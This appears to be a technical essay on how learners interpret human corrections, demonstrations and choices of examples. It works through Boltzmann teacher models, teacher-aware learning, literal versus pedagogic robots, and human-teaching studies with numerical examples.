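The designer sets *e*, the basic size of a correction, and *c*, a small constant that keeps learning from stopping. H(s) is the learner's prediction of what the teacher will say in state *s*, and it moves towards each new signal. If she keeps saying "more", H approaches 1 and the corrections get larger, whereas alternating between "more" and "less" keeps H near zero and makes them smaller.

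Suppose *e* is 0.2, *c* is 0.1, a single feature has the value 1, and H moves halfway towards each signal before the learner takes its step. Starting from a steering angle of 0, three "more" signals raise the angle to 0.12, 0.29 and 0.49. A "less" signal then lowers it only to 0.45. Repeating a correction therefore has a growing effect, whereas repeating a click on the grid has a shrinking one. This suits the two kinds of feedback, because someone who says "more" again means that the last change was too small, while someone who clicks the same arrow again is repeating what she already said.

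The two approaches also generalise differently. A correction to the policy spreads to states with similar features, so if the teacher asks for more steering in one bend, the learner will also steer more in similar bends. This requires neither planning nor a model of where actions lead. But the correction doesn't convey the teacher's reason for the change. If the road changes so that the same features call for a different action, the learner will repeat the old one until she corrects it again. How well this works also depends on the features, and Wout and colleagues note that the original method needs a lot of careful feature design for complex tasks.

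A correction to the reward affects every state from which the learner might reach the same place, even if those states look nothing alike. If an obstacle appears on the map, the learner can plan a new route with the reward it already has, subject to the ambiguities above. But it needs a model of where its actions lead, and it has to plan again after every click. This is easy with 25 tiles but much harder with camera images. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) uses direct corrections for such tasks, including a simulated racing car that the learner drives from images of the track.

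Direct corrections go out of date. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues stress that a correction only improves on what the learner was doing at the time and need not name the best action. Their learner stores its corrections and trains on them again later. Suppose the best steering angle is 0.6. The learner was at 0 when the teacher said "more", so it stored 0.2 as its target. Once it has reached 0.6, training on that target pulls it back towards 0.2. Advice such as "go right from this tile" doesn't go out of date, because it stays correct however the learner behaves.

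*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by having the learner treat each correction as a range of possible actions. "More" at an angle of 0 means a range of actions in that direction rather than exactly 0.2. If the teacher later says "less" at 0.8, the learner combines the two ranges and looks for an angle in between, so the first correction is still useful. In simulations and on real robots, the method performed about as well as the best existing ones when the feedback was accurate, and was considerably more robust when it was noisy or incomplete.

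## What the choice of one state over another tells the learner

A student who teaches the program by clicking one of ten arrows also rejects the other nine. The update described so far ignores those nine and would give the same estimates if the program had picked the arrow at random. Yuan and colleagues call a learner that works this way naive. They compare it with a teacher-aware learner, which also learns from the rejected arrows and needs a model of how the teacher chooses to do so.

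### How much an arrow would help

In the theory, she picks the arrow that would bring the learner's estimates closest to the true rewards. Let *r* be the learner's list of estimates, r* the list of true rewards, and *u* the gradient for one arrow, so that a click on it moves a naive learner from r to r + η · u. The teaching volume of the arrow is the resulting drop in squared distance to the truth:

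TV = ‖r* − r‖² − ‖r* − r − η · u‖² = 2η · ⟨r* − r, u⟩ − η² · ‖u‖²

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The bracketed part is large when the click moves the estimates in the right direction. The last part is a penalty for big steps, which can overshoot, so an arrow can point the right way and still have a negative teaching volume.

The learner can't calculate this, because it doesn't know r*. It can calculate roughly how much an arrow would help if some candidate reward *R* were the true one. Yuan and colleagues replace the first part with a difference between two log-probabilities:

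TV(R) = 2η · ( log P(a | s, R) − log P(a | s, r) ) − η² · ‖u‖²

The more probable the recommended move is under R, compared with the learner's current estimates, the more the arrow would help. If the learner's loss is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum, this version never overstates the progress.

The learner then applies the Boltzmann rule to the teacher's choice of arrow:

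q(arrow) = exp( β · TV ) / Σ exp( β · TV′ )

The sum is over all the arrows the teacher could choose. The parameter β is the learner's confidence that the teacher chooses well. When β is zero, the learner assumes the teacher picks at random, and it behaves exactly like the naive learner.

Only the log-probability of the recommended move in TV(R) depends on the candidate reward. So the learner assumes that, as far as the reward affects her choice, the teacher prefers arrows whose moves are clearly right under the reward she has in mind. If she passes over an arrow, the learner takes this as evidence that its move is less clearly right, or even wrong.

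### The extra term in the update

The teacher-aware learner looks for rewards that make both the recommended move and the teacher's choice of arrow probable. This adds one term to the naive update:

new r = r + η · u(chosen) + 2βη² · ( u(chosen) − average u )

The average covers every arrow on offer, weighted by q. The extra term moves the estimates further in the direction of the chosen arrow and away from where the other arrows would have taken them. The derivation in the paper's supplement has minus signs in front of β in its exponentials, which need to be removed because they would describe a teacher who prefers the least helpful arrow.

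The machine teacher and the learner model each other imperfectly. The teacher always picks the arrow with the highest teaching volume, but the learner's model of the teacher allows for mistakes. The teacher also predicts progress as if the learner were naive, so its predictions are inaccurate for a teacher-aware learner.

### Two forks

Suppose the learner can face two forks, each with a left tile and a right tile, and the walk ends after one step. At fork 1 the right tile is worth 1 and the left tile −1. At fork 2 the right tile is worth 0.1 and the left tile −0.1. All estimates start at 0, the step size η is 1 and β is 0.5. The program offers two arrows, "right" at fork 1 and "right" at fork 2, and both are correct.

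The teacher clicks on fork 1 because the exact teaching volume is 1.5 for the arrow there and −0.3 for the arrow at fork 2, where the naive step would overshoot the small true values.

| | Fork 1, right | Fork 1, left | Fork 2, right | Fork 2, left | Squared distance to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Before the click | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.02 |
| Naive learner | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
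| Teacher-aware learner | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The teacher-aware learner gets closer to the truth from the same click, but it prefers the wrong move at fork 2, where the naive learner has no preference. The teacher skipped that arrow because the difference was small. The learner could not tell whether the teacher skipped it for that reason or because "right" was the wrong move, so it lowered its estimate for the right tile below its estimate for the left. A learner that knew every arrow on offer was correct, as on the students' screen, could have ruled out the second reason.

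The teacher-aware learner's lead in distance doesn't last either. A teacher who went by the teaching volume would click on fork 1 again, because its volume for the teacher-aware learner would still be slightly higher than fork 2's (0.12 compared with 0.10). That second click would raise the teacher-aware learner's squared distance to 0.74, while it would lower the naive learner's to 0.13. The teacher wouldn't click on fork 2 until the third round. A step size of 1 exaggerates such swings.

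The teacher-aware learner can do worse than the naive one if the teacher doesn't choose carefully. Suppose the large difference is really at fork 2 and the small one at fork 1, and she chooses a fork at random and clicks on fork 1. Both learners make the same updates as before, but these now move them away from the truth. The squared distance is 2.32 for the naive learner and 3.97 for the teacher-aware one, which moved much further because it drew a conclusion about fork 2 from a random choice.

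### The two-step version

These figures come from the update formula as written, which takes a single step. Yuan and colleagues' implementation takes two, because calculating q requires a stand-in for the true reward. If the learner uses its current estimates, the two log-probabilities are equal and the expected progress from every arrow is zero. So the learner first makes the naive update, then uses the result as the stand-in and takes the extra step from there.

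In the example, the two-step version ends at 0.61 and −0.61 for fork 1 and −0.20 and 0.20 for fork 2. Its squared distance is 0.49, only slightly better than the naive learner's 0.52. If the teacher clicks at random and the large difference is at fork 2, the squared distance is 3.41.

The result also depends on β in a way that is hard to predict. The next table shows this for the same click, with the large difference at fork 1 and the two-step update.

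| β | Estimate for the right tile at fork 2 | Squared distance to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | −0.203 | 0.489 |
| 1 | −0.319 | 0.567 |
| 2 | −0.359 | 0.610 |
| 5 | −0.110 | 0.477 |
| 10 | −0.005 | 0.517 |

When β is 1 or 2, being teacher-aware does harm, even though the teacher chose exactly according to the theory. When β is 10, it makes almost no difference. The size of the extra step depends on β and on how surprising the teacher's choice was. A very confident learner was already almost certain the teacher would click on fork 1, so it learns little from the click.

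### What the theorem promises

Yuan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the teacher-aware learner ends up at least as close to the truth as a naive learner that starts from the same estimates and receives the same example. There are three main conditions:

- The example the teacher chose must also come out as the most helpful one when the learner uses its naive update as the stand-in for the truth.
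- No example may produce an arbitrarily large update.
- The difference between the update from the chosen example and the update from the runner-up must point towards the truth, at least roughly.

In the fork example, all three hold when the large difference is at fork 1, but the last one fails when the large difference is at fork 2.

The theorem then guarantees that the learner makes at least as much progress as the naive one if β is large enough. In the proof, the probability left for the examples the teacher passed over shrinks exponentially as β grows, which outweighs the growth in β. So the extra step shrinks towards zero, while its direction approaches the difference between the chosen example and the runner-up. A small enough step in roughly the right direction can't increase the distance.

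This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It applies to a learner whose extra step may be too small to matter, and it doesn't cover moderate values of β, such as the 1 and 2 in the table. A second result extends the comparison to a whole course of teaching but needs two more assumptions: the available examples must closely represent the full set, and a learner that starts a round closer to the truth must still be closer after the best available example. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof of the second assumption for squared loss, which is not the loss the grid learner uses.

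They also assume convex losses in their theory. The loss is convex at a single fork, but it may not be on a map where one move leads to further choices, and Li, Sui and Burdick's warning about getting stuck applies there. Evidence for the teacher-aware learner on the grid therefore has to come from experiments.

### Results with machine teachers

In each round on the eight-by-eight maps, the program drew 20 tile-move pairs, and the machine teacher picked the one with the highest teaching volume. Yuan and colleagues ran every condition with 20 random seeds and measured the distance to the true rewards, the difference between the learner's policy and the correct one, and the reward the learner collected.

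They compared four ways of learning. One learner used all 20 pairs, another used a single random pair, a third was naive but had the helpful teacher, and the last was teacher-aware with the same teacher. The first two did almost equally well. The helpful teacher improved the naive learner slightly but noticeably. The teacher-aware learner did far better than the others and converged within 2,000 rounds, when the naive learner was still far from converging in most tasks. It kept an advantage even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had passed over, and did better the more of them it saw. It also did well on maps where only three tiles had any reward. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in regression and image classification. They present these results as learning curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

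Two details of the set-up may have helped the teacher-aware learner. The first is that it took larger steps. With a step size of 0.001 and the β of 25,000 that Yuan and colleagues used on the random maps, the comparison in the update has 50 times the weight of the naive step. All the learners had the same step size, so a naive learner with a larger one might have closed part of the gap. Larger steps can't be the whole explanation, though, since the advantage disappeared on the students' maps when the arrows came from a random teacher.

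The second is the mix of examples. According to the supplement, the program drew the 20 pairs from all 256 combinations of a tile and a move. Many of the pairs would therefore have included a poor move, and a learner that lowers its estimate of the moves the teacher passed over would usually have been right. The same inference is much riskier on the students' screen, where every arrow was correct.

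The designer also has to choose β. Yuan and colleagues started at 10,000 and searched for the largest value at which the learner did not put all the probability on one example. In one image task, they reduced β over time because the teacher and the learner described the images differently, and the learner's model of the teacher's choices was likely to become less accurate as teaching went on.

### A teacher who picks the least helpful example

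Yuan and colleagues also tried an adversarial teacher, who gives correct examples but always picks the least helpful one. The naive learner barely improved, but the teacher-aware learner, with β set to a negative number, kept learning steadily.

In the fork example, an adversarial teacher clicks on fork 2, where the difference is small. The naive learner ends at 0.5 and −0.5 there and learns nothing about fork 1, so its squared distance rises from 2.02 to 2.32. A learner with β at −0.5 also infers the correct move at fork 1, because the teacher avoided that fork. The one-step formula gives 0.25 for both right tiles and −0.25 for both left ones, and the distance falls to 1.17.

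This works because the researchers told the learner which kind of teacher it had. If they had given it the wrong sign for β, it would have drawn the opposite conclusion. So the experiment shows that a teacher's choices carry information whenever the learner knows how she makes them. It doesn't show how the learner could find that out.

### Why a good teacher doesn't act like an expert

The same question arises when the teacher performs the task herself. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she simply does it well. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a person who wants the learner to succeed has a reason to behave differently.

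Teaching can be modeled as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. She has a reason to teach because she gains when the robot understands her. In the version closest to ordinary teaching, she acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone.

In their example, she wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She can make two items in any combination, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item she values more, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

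Suppose θ is 0.49. If the expert makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

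Making one paperclip and one staple leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92 · (1 − θ), so making one of each is better when θ is above 41/92. By the same reasoning, it is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that they act as experts. The proof shows only that doing so helps in some games. To test whether it also helps in a less contrived task, they simulated a robot that watches a path across a grid and then has to act from a random starting point. The robot used a standard method that assumes the path comes from someone who is just doing the task. For each of 500 random rewards, they compared an expert's path with one chosen to inform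 the robot.

The expert went straight to the tile with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that tile was but little else. In one example, the informative path visited both areas of high reward. Across the 500 rewards, informative paths led to better estimates and better behaviour, whether the reward had 3 or 10 features. No people took part in this experiment.

The robot did best when it modelled the human as good but not perfect. It learned nothing from her path when it modelled her behaviour as random. When it modelled her as perfect, too many rewards predicted the same path, so she couldn't signal which reward she meant.

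People do depart from expert behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first published in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 people to walk across a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points, which makes eight possible rewards. Half the people only had to score points. The others also earned a bonus based on how well someone else did after watching them.

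The people who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it visited more kinds of safe tile, stayed on coloured tiles when a white one would have been just as good, and sometimes walked in loops. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard learner, with no theory of teaching, recovered the rewards better from their paths than from the efficient routes. So a good teacher can help a naive learner, as the machine teacher did on the grid, but this doesn't settle whether the learner should assume that its teacher is good.

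### The danger of assuming a helpful teacher

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when the learner misjudges whether a person is trying to teach it. The paper calls a person who is just doing the task literal and one who is trying to inform the learner pedagogic. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, as the naive learner does, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic, as the teacher-aware learner does.

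Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees someone take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route with equal probability, whereas a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that started with even odds and assumes the person is literal now thinks it two-thirds likely that the grass is forbidden, while one that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain of it. That certainty is unfounded if the person was just walking home.

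Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any game in which the person and the robot want the same thing. U is how well the pair does:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The proof combines three inequalities. With a pedagogic person, a pedagogic robot does at least as well as a literal one, because it is by definition the best response to that person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, also by definition. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because it is the best response to that person. A pedagogic robot with a literal person therefore does no better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person.

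This doesn't settle which robot to build. The two mismatches involve different people, and some of the difference between them may come from one person being a better teacher. A designer can choose the robot but not the people, and the pedagogic robot appears at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. The better choice depends on how many people teach in the way the robot assumes.

The stronger evidence comes from real people. Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the paths that Ho and colleagues had collected, and each robot guessed which of the eight rewards the person had in mind. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. The pedagogic robot also lost its advantage with people who were trying to teach, the situation it was built for. The literal robot did slightly better with them,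 though the difference was not statistically significant.

In simulations with artificial teachers who followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot did have the advantage over the literal one. Real teachers must therefore have differed from the model. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were demonstrating it. The rest of the demonstrators seem to have behaved more like people just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

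They also let each person switch between the two ways of acting from one step to the next. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time with an even mix for everybody, and 90% with a separate mix fitted to each person, so the variation between people did more harm than the average departure from the model. Even at 90%, it would have beaten the literal robot in the simulations. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

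Giving the robot a better model of people may not improve its guesses about the reward. Milli and Dragan tried the mixed model, which predicted the paths much better, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. Suppose there are two possible rewards and nine observed demonstrations. Six are of kinds that only one of the rewards produces, so both models interpret them correctly. The other three are ambiguous, and two of them come from the second reward. One model treats the ambiguous kind as equally likely under both rewards. The other treats it as twice as likely under the second, which makes it better at inferring the reward in the ambiguous cases but worse at predicting how often the clear ones occur.

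The first model gives the nine demonstrations four times the probability that the second model does. But it gives the correct rewards a combined probability of only 1/8, compared with 4/27 for the second model. The paper prints the second figure with an extra factor of 2/3 by mistake, which would make it smaller than 1/8 and reverse the conclusion.

Milli and Dragan suggest helping people teach better, perhaps by giving them simpler learners that are easier to understand, rather than building learners with more elaborate models of their teachers.

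### An argument for the teacher-aware robot

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argues instead that a robot that treats actions as signals responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the robot, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and each has one block left to place. The first possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. The person wants the first shape, but the robot assigns it a probability of only 20%. She places her block at the side, which also fits the second shape. A literal robot raises the probability of the first shape to one third at most, however rational it assumes her to be, so it puts its own block on top. Placing her block on top instead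 would spoil the shape, so she has no move that would make the robot build what she wants.

A pedagogic robot infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have started on top, because that would have made the goal clear even to a literal robot. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sign of the first shape and completes it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of inference is optimal in games where each goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't leave the person worse off, if both the person and the robot are perfectly rational. They tested it on the block example without human participants.

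The example shows a weakness of the literal robot, but it also shows the problem that Milli and Dragan describe. Suppose the person wants the second shape and places her block at the side because either order would do. The literal robot puts its block on top and finishes the shape. The pedagogic robot mistakes her move for a signal and builds the wrong shape.

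## Which states people choose to comment on

A teacher-aware learner benefits from the teacher's choice of state only if the teacher chooses with some care. To judge whether people do, researchers compare them with an ideal teacher, who picks the examples that rule out as many wrong rewards as possible.

### The most informative starting tile

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea on a map with two rows of three tiles. The walk ends at the goal, in the top left corner. The middle tile of the top row is grey, and the others are white.

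Suppose the learner uses some energy to step onto a white tile, a different amount to step onto the grey tile, and none to step onto the goal. The teacher knows that the grey tile takes five times as much energy as a white one. The learner knows only that each amount is between 0 and 10, with every combination equally likely. The teacher picks a starting tile and shows the lowest-energy route to the goal.

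| Starting tile | Cheapest route | What the learner can conclude | Combinations still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Up | Nothing about grey | 100% |
| Bottom right | Along the bottom row, then up | Grey costs at least as much as white | 50% |
| Top right | Down, along the bottom row, then up | Grey costs at least three times as much as white | 17% |

From the top right corner, the direct route crosses the grey tile and the detour crosses three white ones. A teacher who takes the detour must think that crossing the grey tile is at least three times as bad as crossing a white one. The learner could infer the same thing from a single arrow pointing down from that corner.

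The best starting tile depends on the reward. If the penalty for grey were only twice the penalty for white, the teacher would take the direct route from the top right corner, which would leave 83% of the combinations possible. She would do better to start at the bottom right, and she would need both demonstrations to teach the learner the correct route from every tile.

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, turned this idea into a benchmark. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as whether a tile is grey. If the teacher takes action *a* in state *s*, the learner concludes that for every other action *b*:

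w · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) ) ≥ 0

The list *w* holds the weights the learner is trying to find. The list μ(s, a) gives the expected total of each feature if the learner takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the teacher's policy, with later amounts discounted. Each inequality rules out some possible weights. To measure the remaining uncertainty, a program draws many random lists of weights and calculates the share that satisfies every inequality. It picks demonstrations one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces this share the most.

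The demonstrations it picks tend to start where two routes are almost equally good, because a slightly different reward would lead to a different route. With random starting tiles, learners needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on one map, and 8 times as many on another, to perform about as well.

Brown and Niekum found that this program often stops too early. If two moves are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner knows that the difference between them is exactly zero. The weights that satisfy this form a slice with no volume, so a random draw almost never hits it. The program then reports no uncertainty, even though the slice may contain many rewards. Brown and Niekum instead treat choosing demonstrations as a set-cover problem. They list the inequalities that a reward must satisfy for the teacher's policy to be the best one, remove the redundant ones, and add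 demonstrations until they have covered the whole list.

On 20 random maps with eight features, the older method stopped after 5 to 8 examples, depending on the number of random draws, and the learner then chose a wrong action in 19% to 31% of states. The set-cover method used 17 examples on average and reduced the error rate to 0.7%. It stops once the examples determine the best actions, even if the exact reward is still uncertain. On the six-tile map, it would stop after the demonstration from the top right corner. The penalty for grey could still be three times or ten times the penalty for white, but the best routes are the same either way.

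This standard can conflict with the teaching volume, which favours arrows whose moves are clearly right. A learner that eliminates rewards learns more from close decisions, so a state can be a good choice for one learner and a poor one for another. A Boltzmann-rational teacher also makes the most mistakes on close decisions, so the standard suits a teacher who never picks the wrong action.

### What people choose without instruction

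Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people online to teach a robot to cross the terrain of a foreign planet. When a participant clicked on a tile, the program drew the best route from there. Participants could therefore choose where to teach but could not demonstrate a wrong move, as with the ten arrows on the students' screen. Cakmak and Lopes asked them to pick the most informative routes and offered a $4 prize for the best teaching with the fewest examples.

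In each of the four tasks, ten of the twenty participants also received guidance. The guidance was to show the robot all types of terrain and to start where the alternative routes were also good options, because the robot learns little from a route if the alternatives are obviously bad.

| Task | Optimal teachers, unguided | Optimal teachers, guided | Uncertainty left, unguided | Uncertainty left, guided | Best possible |
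|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two equal treasures | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| One treasure worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Without guidance, only 5 of 40 people taught optimally. In the second task, more than half of the possible rewards were still consistent with what the average unguided teacher had shown. Some participants assumed that the longest route would teach the most, and others started very close to the goal, where few decisions remained.

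With guidance, 17 of 40 people taught optimally, and the average uncertainty fell in every task. But the groups were small, and the fall was statistically significant only in the task with dark terrain that carried a penalty. Cakmak and Lopes write that the significant fall was in the task with two equal treasures, which contradicts their own test results.

People also fall short of the ideal with simpler material. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz asked 24 people to teach a robot what counts as a "house" made of two paper shapes. A house has a pink triangle on top and a square of any colour at the bottom, and both pieces can be any size.

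An ideal teacher needs five examples. She shows one house, then another that differs from it in every irrelevant property, which proves that those properties don't matter. Then she shows three objects that are not houses, each differing from a house in just one relevant property.

Almost everyone began with a house, but only 2 of the 24 people ever changed all the irrelevant properties at once. Only about a third of the counterexamples were as informative as they could have been. Six people taught the concept completely, needing 10.7 examples on average.

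In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz asked ten people to use as few examples and questions as possible, but the kinds of example they chose hardly changed, and only two of them taught the concept completely. Another ten people learned the five-example strategy. Over the first five examples, the robot's average score for recognising the concept, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 with these teachers and 0.52 with those who were only asked to be efficient. An ideal teacher would have achieved 0.82. The people who learned the strategy found the counterexamples hardest, and only one of them finished in five examples.

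*Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) found a similar pattern among 160 people who taught a program to recognise types of cartoon face, such as an angry one. Without instructions, 17 of 80 people gave enough examples to identify the type, and one of them did so with the fewest possible. With step-by-step instructions, 41 of 80 succeeded, 17 of them with the fewest possible. After as many examples as an ideal teacher would have needed, the program classified 39% of faces correctly on average if its teacher had no instructions and 82% if its teacher had them. Most people in the group with instructions reported no trouble following the steps, so some must have made mistakes without noticing.

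In a follow-up with 40 more people, general advice to show borderline cases helped less than exact steps. Participants complained that the general advice left out how many examples to give and when to stop. The planet study also gave general guidance, because nobody has a simple step-by-step procedure for teaching rewards.

### People do choose in order to inform

The walking experiments by Ho and colleagues give a more favourable picture, since people who wanted to teach took different paths from people who were only doing the task. Ho and colleagues explain this with a model of a teacher who picks the path that best conveys the reward:

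P(path j | R) = L(R | j)^α / Σ L(R | j′)^α

L(R | j) is the probability that a standard learner would assign to the true reward *R* after watching path *j*, and the sum is over all the paths the teacher could take. As in the Boltzmann rule, α measures reliability, in this case how reliably she picks the most revealing path.

Imagine two rows of three tiles, with goal X in the top left corner, goal Y in the top right, and the start in the middle of the bottom row. The teacher can reach X in two steps, either left then up or up then left. Someone who only wants to reach X has no reason to prefer either route. But going up first leads to the tile between the two goals, where someone heading for Y might also go.

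Suppose a slightly careless walker who wants X takes each of these two routes 45% of the time and ends up at Y by mistake the other 10% (8% through the middle tile and 2% along the outside). The figures are mirrored for a walker who wants Y. A learner that starts with even odds is 96% sure that the walker wants X after seeing the outer route to X, but only 85% sure after seeing the inner one. With α at 10, the teacher takes the outer route 77% of the time and the inner one 23%.

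In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues tested this prediction on a grid with three possible goals. They recruited 60 people and analysed data from 59. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner would do after watching them. The model favoured a particular approach to two of the goals. People teaching took it in an average of 1.82 rounds per goal, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. The paper gives the maximum as three rounds per goal, but its list of rounds includes one of these goals only twice.

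The teachers did more than they had to, since arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway. On the way to the third goal, they also changed direction more than once in 0.83 rounds on average, compared with 0.26 for the others, which the model didn't predict. Ho and colleagues suggest that they swerved to show that they were heading directly for it.

In the second experiment, which used three colours of tile, teachers looped back over safe tiles. Once they reached a coloured tile, 87% of their remaining visits were to coloured tiles, compared with 82% for people who were just doing the task. The two groups earned about the same number of points, so the teachers gave the extra information without measurably lowering their scores. People may be less willing to inform the learner when every detour leaves them worse off.

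### Better than doing the task, worse than the ideal

These findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Ho and colleagues compare people who are teaching with people who aren't, while the studies by Cakmak and her co-authors compare human teachers with an ideal teacher. People who are teaching can do better than people who aren't and still do worse than the ideal teacher. The planet study had no group that chose starting tiles without trying to inform the robot, so it can't show how much the unguided teachers' efforts helped.

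Cakmak and Thomaz make a similar point about an earlier experiment by Shafto and Goodman, in which people taught rectangles by giving a fixed number of examples. People's choices closely matched those of a model that picks the most informative examples. But the model was optimized only for that fixed number, whereas an ideal teacher would also choose how many examples to give and of which kind.

The tasks also demand different amounts of calculation. Stepping on an orange tile obviously shows that orange is safe, but to find the best starting tile on the planet, participants had to weigh the lengths of two routes against the penalty for crossing the terrain and look for where these nearly balanced. They could not make up for a poor starting tile by walking in loops, because the program drew the rest of the route.

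People may also have the wrong learner in mind. Many participants in the face study changed one feature at a time, and in other tasks people often began with easy, typical examples. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest these participants were treating the program like a human pupil, who might struggle to notice several changes at once. They stress that such examples may well be ideal for a different learner.

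The students who clicked on arrows were in a position more like the planet teachers' than like that of Ho and colleagues' walkers, so we would expect their choices to be generally informative but rarely the best available.

### Who should pick the state

If people choose states imperfectly, the program could choose for them. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches in virtual reality. Participants sorted coloured objects in a workshop while a robot carried crates past them and two other robots. They gave the robot a thumbs up or down for whether it kept enough distance. In one group, 23 people opened the rating window whenever they liked. In the other, 21 people saw the window at every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

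The prompted group gave more ratings per person (9.2 compared with 5.2), and a larger share of them were positive (93% compared with 78%). Coroiu and colleagues then checked how well the ratings matched a questionnaire on how safe each person had felt. When people chose when to give a rating, each additional unit on the normalised safety scale nearly tripled the odds of a thumbs up. In the prompted group, the odds barely changed. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0 on the model's scale, with a 95% interval that excluded zero but was wide, from 0.13 to 1.9.

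The researchers measured effort with a mental workload questionnaire and the time people spent on each rating. They found no credible difference in either and conclude that prompting collects more data without extra effort. That conclusion is too strong, because the study was small enough that it could have missed a moderate difference in workload. And if each rating takes about as long in both groups, 76% more ratings take about 76% more time.

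Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that people who chose the moment themselves responded more to physical danger, measured by how close the robot was to a collision in the five seconds before the rating. The evidence is weak. The interval for the difference includes zero, and if anything, the estimates link danger to fewer thumbs up only in the prompted group.

The prompts also came just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a positive mood. A prompt right after a near miss might have produced very different ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that prompts are bad in general. No robot learned from the ratings, so it's also unclear whether the better match with people's feelings would have led to better behaviour. When people choose when to give feedback, they may give none. Four of the original 48 participants gave none, and the researchers excluded them from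 the analysis.

A program can choose states better than by taking every third crate. Brown and Niekum compared several ways for a learner to pick which state to ask about, using 100 random maps. Asking about the state where the learner was least sure which action to take worked no better in the end than asking at random. Asking about the state where its current choice might lose the most reward came close to their set-cover benchmark. A learner that asks good questions could therefore do better than one that waits for an unguided person to find the best states, though the answers in this test came from a program that always knew the right action.

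People can also choose what to comment on with suggestions from a program. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a screen that arranges recordings of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar behaviours next to each other. The user selects two groups of recordings and says which group is better. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, for which several copies of the reward model give different predictions. The user can ignore these suggestions.

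If someone teaching a robot to walk only tells it that standing is better than lying on the ground, it will learn to stand still. The teacher also has to compare less obvious pairs, such as crawling forward and lying still. This resembles the advice to show borderline cases, which people in the earlier studies seldom followed without prompting.

The researchers tested the idea with artificial users on six tasks. Letting the user choose the groups led to final rewards 69% higher, on a normalised scale, than with the usual method, in which the program picks two recordings at a time. When the program picked the groups, the gain was 41% and not statistically significant. The difference between the two ways of choosing groups was not significant either. The artificial user who chose freely had the advantage of knowing the true rewards, which no real person does, and used them to pick groups spread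 evenly from bad to good.

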